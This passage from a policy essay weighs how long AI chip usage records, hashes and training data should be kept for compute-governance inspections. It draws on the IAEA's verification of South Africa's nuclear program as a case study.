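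This is a good objection to keeping records as a way of containing a capability. It has less force when the aim is to find out who released a particular model, such as one with a hidden flaw that is still running in a hospital's software. Governments may also want to know whether a company that asks them to trust its declarations in 2035 was telling the truth in 2027.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program is one example of late discovery. The country began producing highly enriched uranium for the weapons in January 1978 and admitted to the program in March 1993. But a good inspection system should make such cases rare. Shavit's design is meant to catch a forbidden run within about a month of its end.

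The benefit of keeping records longer depends on how quickly inspectors find breaches. If they found half of the remaining hidden breaches each year, 3 percent would still be hidden after five years, but if they found a tenth each year, 59 percent would be. Nobody knows the real rate, because nobody has operated such a system. The breaches that stay hidden longest are also likely to involve the most capable and determined violators, so even a few could matter a great deal.

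Late evidence may be of limited use in court. Under 28 U.S.C. 2462, the US government generally has five years from a violation to sue for a civil penalty. Unless Congress set a longer limit for chip rules, if an inspector proved in 2035 that a chip's first owner broke a rule in 2027, the government could no longer sue for a fine. The finding could still matter under a treaty or in deciding whether to keep a model in use.

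Other evidence can partly replace the chip's records. Developers keep experiment logs, cloud companies keep billing records, and employees remember what they worked on. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. A chip log is still worth having because it comes from a different source. A company can edit its own database, but making the edited version agree with timestamped chip logs, a cloud provider's invoices and a former engineer's account would be much harder.

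The hashes and totals take up almost no space, but the files they summarize can fill thousands of drives. Baker and colleagues estimate that one month of storage for the data a deployed model processes would add roughly 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it. They assume a two-terabyte drive that costs $90 and lasts a year. By the same figures, storing the data for fifteen years, or 180 times as long, would raise the extra cost to about 3.4 percent. That is affordable but no longer negligible, and the company might never look at the data again.

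### How secrets age

The risk of leaks is a bigger drawback of keeping records than the expense. Training data can include medical records or classified intelligence, and Baker and colleagues warn that merely storing it creates this risk. Some AI companies already let customers choose to have none of their data retained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the data could be stored for as little as a few days, especially when inspectors find no discrepancies. They would also let large customers store their own data, exempt small customers, or keep only a small random sample chosen by inspectors.

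The risk grows with time and with the number of copies. If each custodian has a chance b of suffering a leak in any year, and n custodians hold the files for t years, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − b)<sup>nt</sup>

If each custodian has a 1 percent chance of a leak each year, one custodian has about a 5 percent chance of a leak over five years. With two custodians over 20 years, the chance of at least one leak is 33 percent. Adding a second custodian makes the evidence more likely to survive but also more likely to be stolen. Custodians who use the same software could fail together, so the true figure might be lower or higher than this simple calculation suggests.

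A single deletion date would keep some files too long and delete others too soon, because the information in them stays sensitive for different lengths of time. The settings of a 2027 training run would interest a competitor in 2028 but would probably be of little use by 2040. A patient's medical history in the training data could embarrass the patient for life, and data about dangerous viruses could stay dangerous for as long as the viruses do.

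Hashes and totals are much safer to keep. Hashes don't reveal the files behind them. Monthly totals would reveal when the example fleet's big training run took place, but the seller would care much less about that in 2046 than in 2031.

### Proving a run and totaling use

How long the records must be kept also depends on what they have to prove. Inspectors may need only one surviving record to show that a forbidden run took place. Shavit argues that a single chip with a snapshot from the run is enough, as long as inspectors can match the snapshot to an authentic training transcript.

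The example fleet has more than enough evidence for this purpose. If each of its 92,000 hashes independently had only a one in 10,000 chance of surviving, about nine would remain on average, and the probability of losing all of them would be about one in 10,000. This estimate does not cover a deliberate effort to destroy every chip or the loss of the only transcript.

Showing that no forbidden run took place is much harder. Baker and colleagues call the method compute accounting. Inspectors verify how much computing an owner did and check that the owner's declared activities account for a high fraction of it. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

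To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations during the first owner's four years, inspectors would have to account for all but about 1.25 percent of the fleet's work. Such a run takes about 2.8 million chip-hours at full H100 speed. The fleet would have done about 222 million chip-hours of work before the sale if its chips were busy 70 percent of the time and 5 percent failed each year.

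The 1,855 chips that failed before the sale would have accounted for about 22 million of those chip-hours. If their records disappeared with them, the gap could hide nearly eight such runs. The loss would barely affect inspectors' ability to prove that the 2027 run happened.

Copying the records regularly would solve most of this problem. If each chip sent its total to a registry once a year, each failed chip would leave an average of half a year's use unrecorded. Across all failed chips, that is about 5.7 million chip-hours, still enough for two hidden runs. With monthly copies, the gap would normally be less than 1 million chip-hours.

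Totals show how long the chips worked, but the inspectors also have to estimate how many of those hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues give one way of doing this:

h = D / (P · u)

Here h is the number of chip-hours explained, D is the number of operations the owner declared, P is a chip's peak number of operations per hour, and u is utilization, the share of that peak the program achieved. Utilization ranges from under 1 percent to around 90 percent, and training runs commonly reach about 50 percent.

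An error in u can make an honest owner look guilty. If the fleet's 92-day run achieved 40 percent utilization, it performed about 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 22 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumed 50 percent would expect the run to have taken only 17.7 million, leaving 4.4 million chip-hours unexplained. In 2027 the inspector could check the assumption by measuring similar programs on similar chips, but by 2042 the chips would be gone, and perhaps the software too. Inspectors should therefore do the accounting while the hardware is in service, and keep the signed result along with the totals.

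Some rules require much less record-keeping. A cap on how many chips a company may own requires ownership records but no usage records. A rule that a company must run a certain safety test requires a record of that test, and the rest of the chips' history doesn't matter. Near-complete records are necessary mainly for rules that forbid something, because the missing records could be the ones that show a violation.

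### What South Africa's old records could show

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them in secret. In 1991 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had to check whether it had declared all its nuclear material. The pilot enrichment plant, which had produced the highly enriched uranium, closed in February 1990. Workers had removed the equipment from the plant's most important stages before inspectors arrived. The inspectors had to rely on records and on what the plant had produced, as they would with a scrapped chip.

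South Africa was required to keep only five years of records, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. If a plant had kept only the minimum, the inspection team that started work in December 1991 would have had records only from December 1986, covering the last three of nearly 12 years of production. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the US government laboratory PNNL, a former inspector says the team could assess completeness only because the South Africans had kept 15 years of records.

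The inspectors first tried to balance the uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need:

F · x<sub>F</sub> = P · x<sub>P</sub> + W · x<sub>W</sub> + L

F is the amount of uranium that went in, P is the amount that came out as enriched product, and W is the amount that came out as depleted waste. Each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material, and L stands for losses. If the two sides don't match, someone may have hidden some of the product, or the measurements may be wrong.

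The two sides didn't match. The IAEA thought poor measurement might explain it, because the plant's managers considered the depleted uranium nearly worthless and had no formal program for checking their measurements of it. Small errors in those measurements matter a great deal. Making one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium leaves about 217 kilograms of waste, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. An error of 0.05 percentage points in that figure shifts the balance by 0.11 kilograms of uranium-235, or 12 percent of the amount in the product.

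The inspectors therefore also compared the operating records of electricity use, equipment running time, and material going in and out. These agreed with each other and with the declared production. In another interview for PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an inspector describes reconstructing the plant's 15-year history and estimating how much it could have made. He didn't know the declared figure until he had given his own. He says the work would have been hopeless without help from the plant's former staff and scientists, who explained chemical problems that had reduced its output.

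By September 1993, after examining many thousands of records, the team had greatly reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The inspectors had also sent samples of the records to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and ink to make sure the records weren't recent forgeries. PNNL's interviewees recall that the results all agreed. Timestamps would serve the same purpose in a chip log.

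South Africa's nuclear records were much better at showing quantities than purposes. The inspectors' 1992 report found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* observes that the report also didn't mention any sign of a weapons program. South Africa had melted down the weapons and declared the uranium without explaining what it had been for. One of the inspectors said later that the amount was too large for the country's research reactor, so the agency would have had to raise the matter if the government hadn't confessed. Similarly, a chip registry with good totals could show that a company did far more computing than its declared models needed, but not what the rest was for.

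Other gaps in the records were never filled. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because the staff considered it ordinary metal. There were no records of how workers took apart the first device, which was built for a demonstration test. The government also destroyed most of the program's classified documents, finishing the day before it announced the program's existence. South African History Online puts the number destroyed at about 12,000.

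Some of the destruction was nonproliferation policy. The IAEA team itself recommended destroying the remaining weapons archives after three months, because they could help someone build a bomb. Before that, inspectors matched the serial numbers on surviving weapon parts to logbooks from the archives.

The inspectors then lost their own records. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, explains that the IAEA kept the team's notes, photographs and detailed findings locked up and gave no copies to member states. By 2004 staff could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed those in 2009. Kelley, who had been the team's nuclear weapons expert, reconstructed much of the history from memory.

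South Africa is a favorable case for keeping records a long time, and AI companies may not resemble it. The government wanted to be believed and gave inspectors whatever access they asked for, and the inspectors could still weigh and test the uranium. Highly enriched uranium from 1978 was also just as useful for a weapon in 1993, whereas an AI model 15 years behind the frontier would probably have lost most of its importance. The case is good evidence that inspectors can use old operating records to settle a question about quantities, but weaker evidence that anyone will still need the answer for AI.

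### Keeping the totals and deleting the details

A compromise would be to delete the training data, settings and snapshots after a limited period, and to keep the ownership entries, monthly totals and hashes for much longer. Nine years of monthly totals for all 10,000 chips would take up less than 9 megabytes at eight bytes per total. Each kind of file to be deleted could have its own retention period, and an open investigation or unexplained discrepancy would suspend deletion.

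This is what an inspector could still learn in 2042 if the details had gone:

| Question | Answer from the remaining records |
|---|---|
| Who owned the chips in April 2027? | Yes, from the ownership entries |
| How heavily did the fleet run that spring? | Yes, from the monthly totals |
| Did the fleet train this exact copy of a model? | Yes, if the chips logged a hash of the final weights |
| Was the declared training run genuine? | Only what earlier inspectors reported |
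| Did the training data include certain virus sequences? | No, unless someone else kept a copy of the data |

Hashes can still be useful after the files are gone, because another copy may turn up. Suppose an engineer who left the company in 2030 comes forward ten years later with part of the training data. If inspectors still hold the hashes of the training transcript, they can check whether the data is what the company used. Without the hashes, the company could dismiss it as a forgery. If the company had submitted hashes of a false transcript, the check would fail, and the engineer would need a copy of one of the snapshots that the chips themselves had logged.

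Thieves could use the same check to convince buyers that stolen files were real. The registry should therefore show hashes only to inspectors, even if it makes ownership entries public.

A company that knows the deletion date could also try to stall until it passes, so inspectors would need to finish their reruns and chip-hour accounting before then. Their report would have to last as long as the totals. Something close to this happened by accident in South Africa. The IAEA's published conclusions survived and are still useful, but Kelley writes that the agency has little historical record to help it assess a similar case. Giving the inspectors' full report to at least two custodians would have prevented that loss at almost no cost. However, if a report contains weapons designs or a company's training methods, a second copy also increases the risk of a leak.
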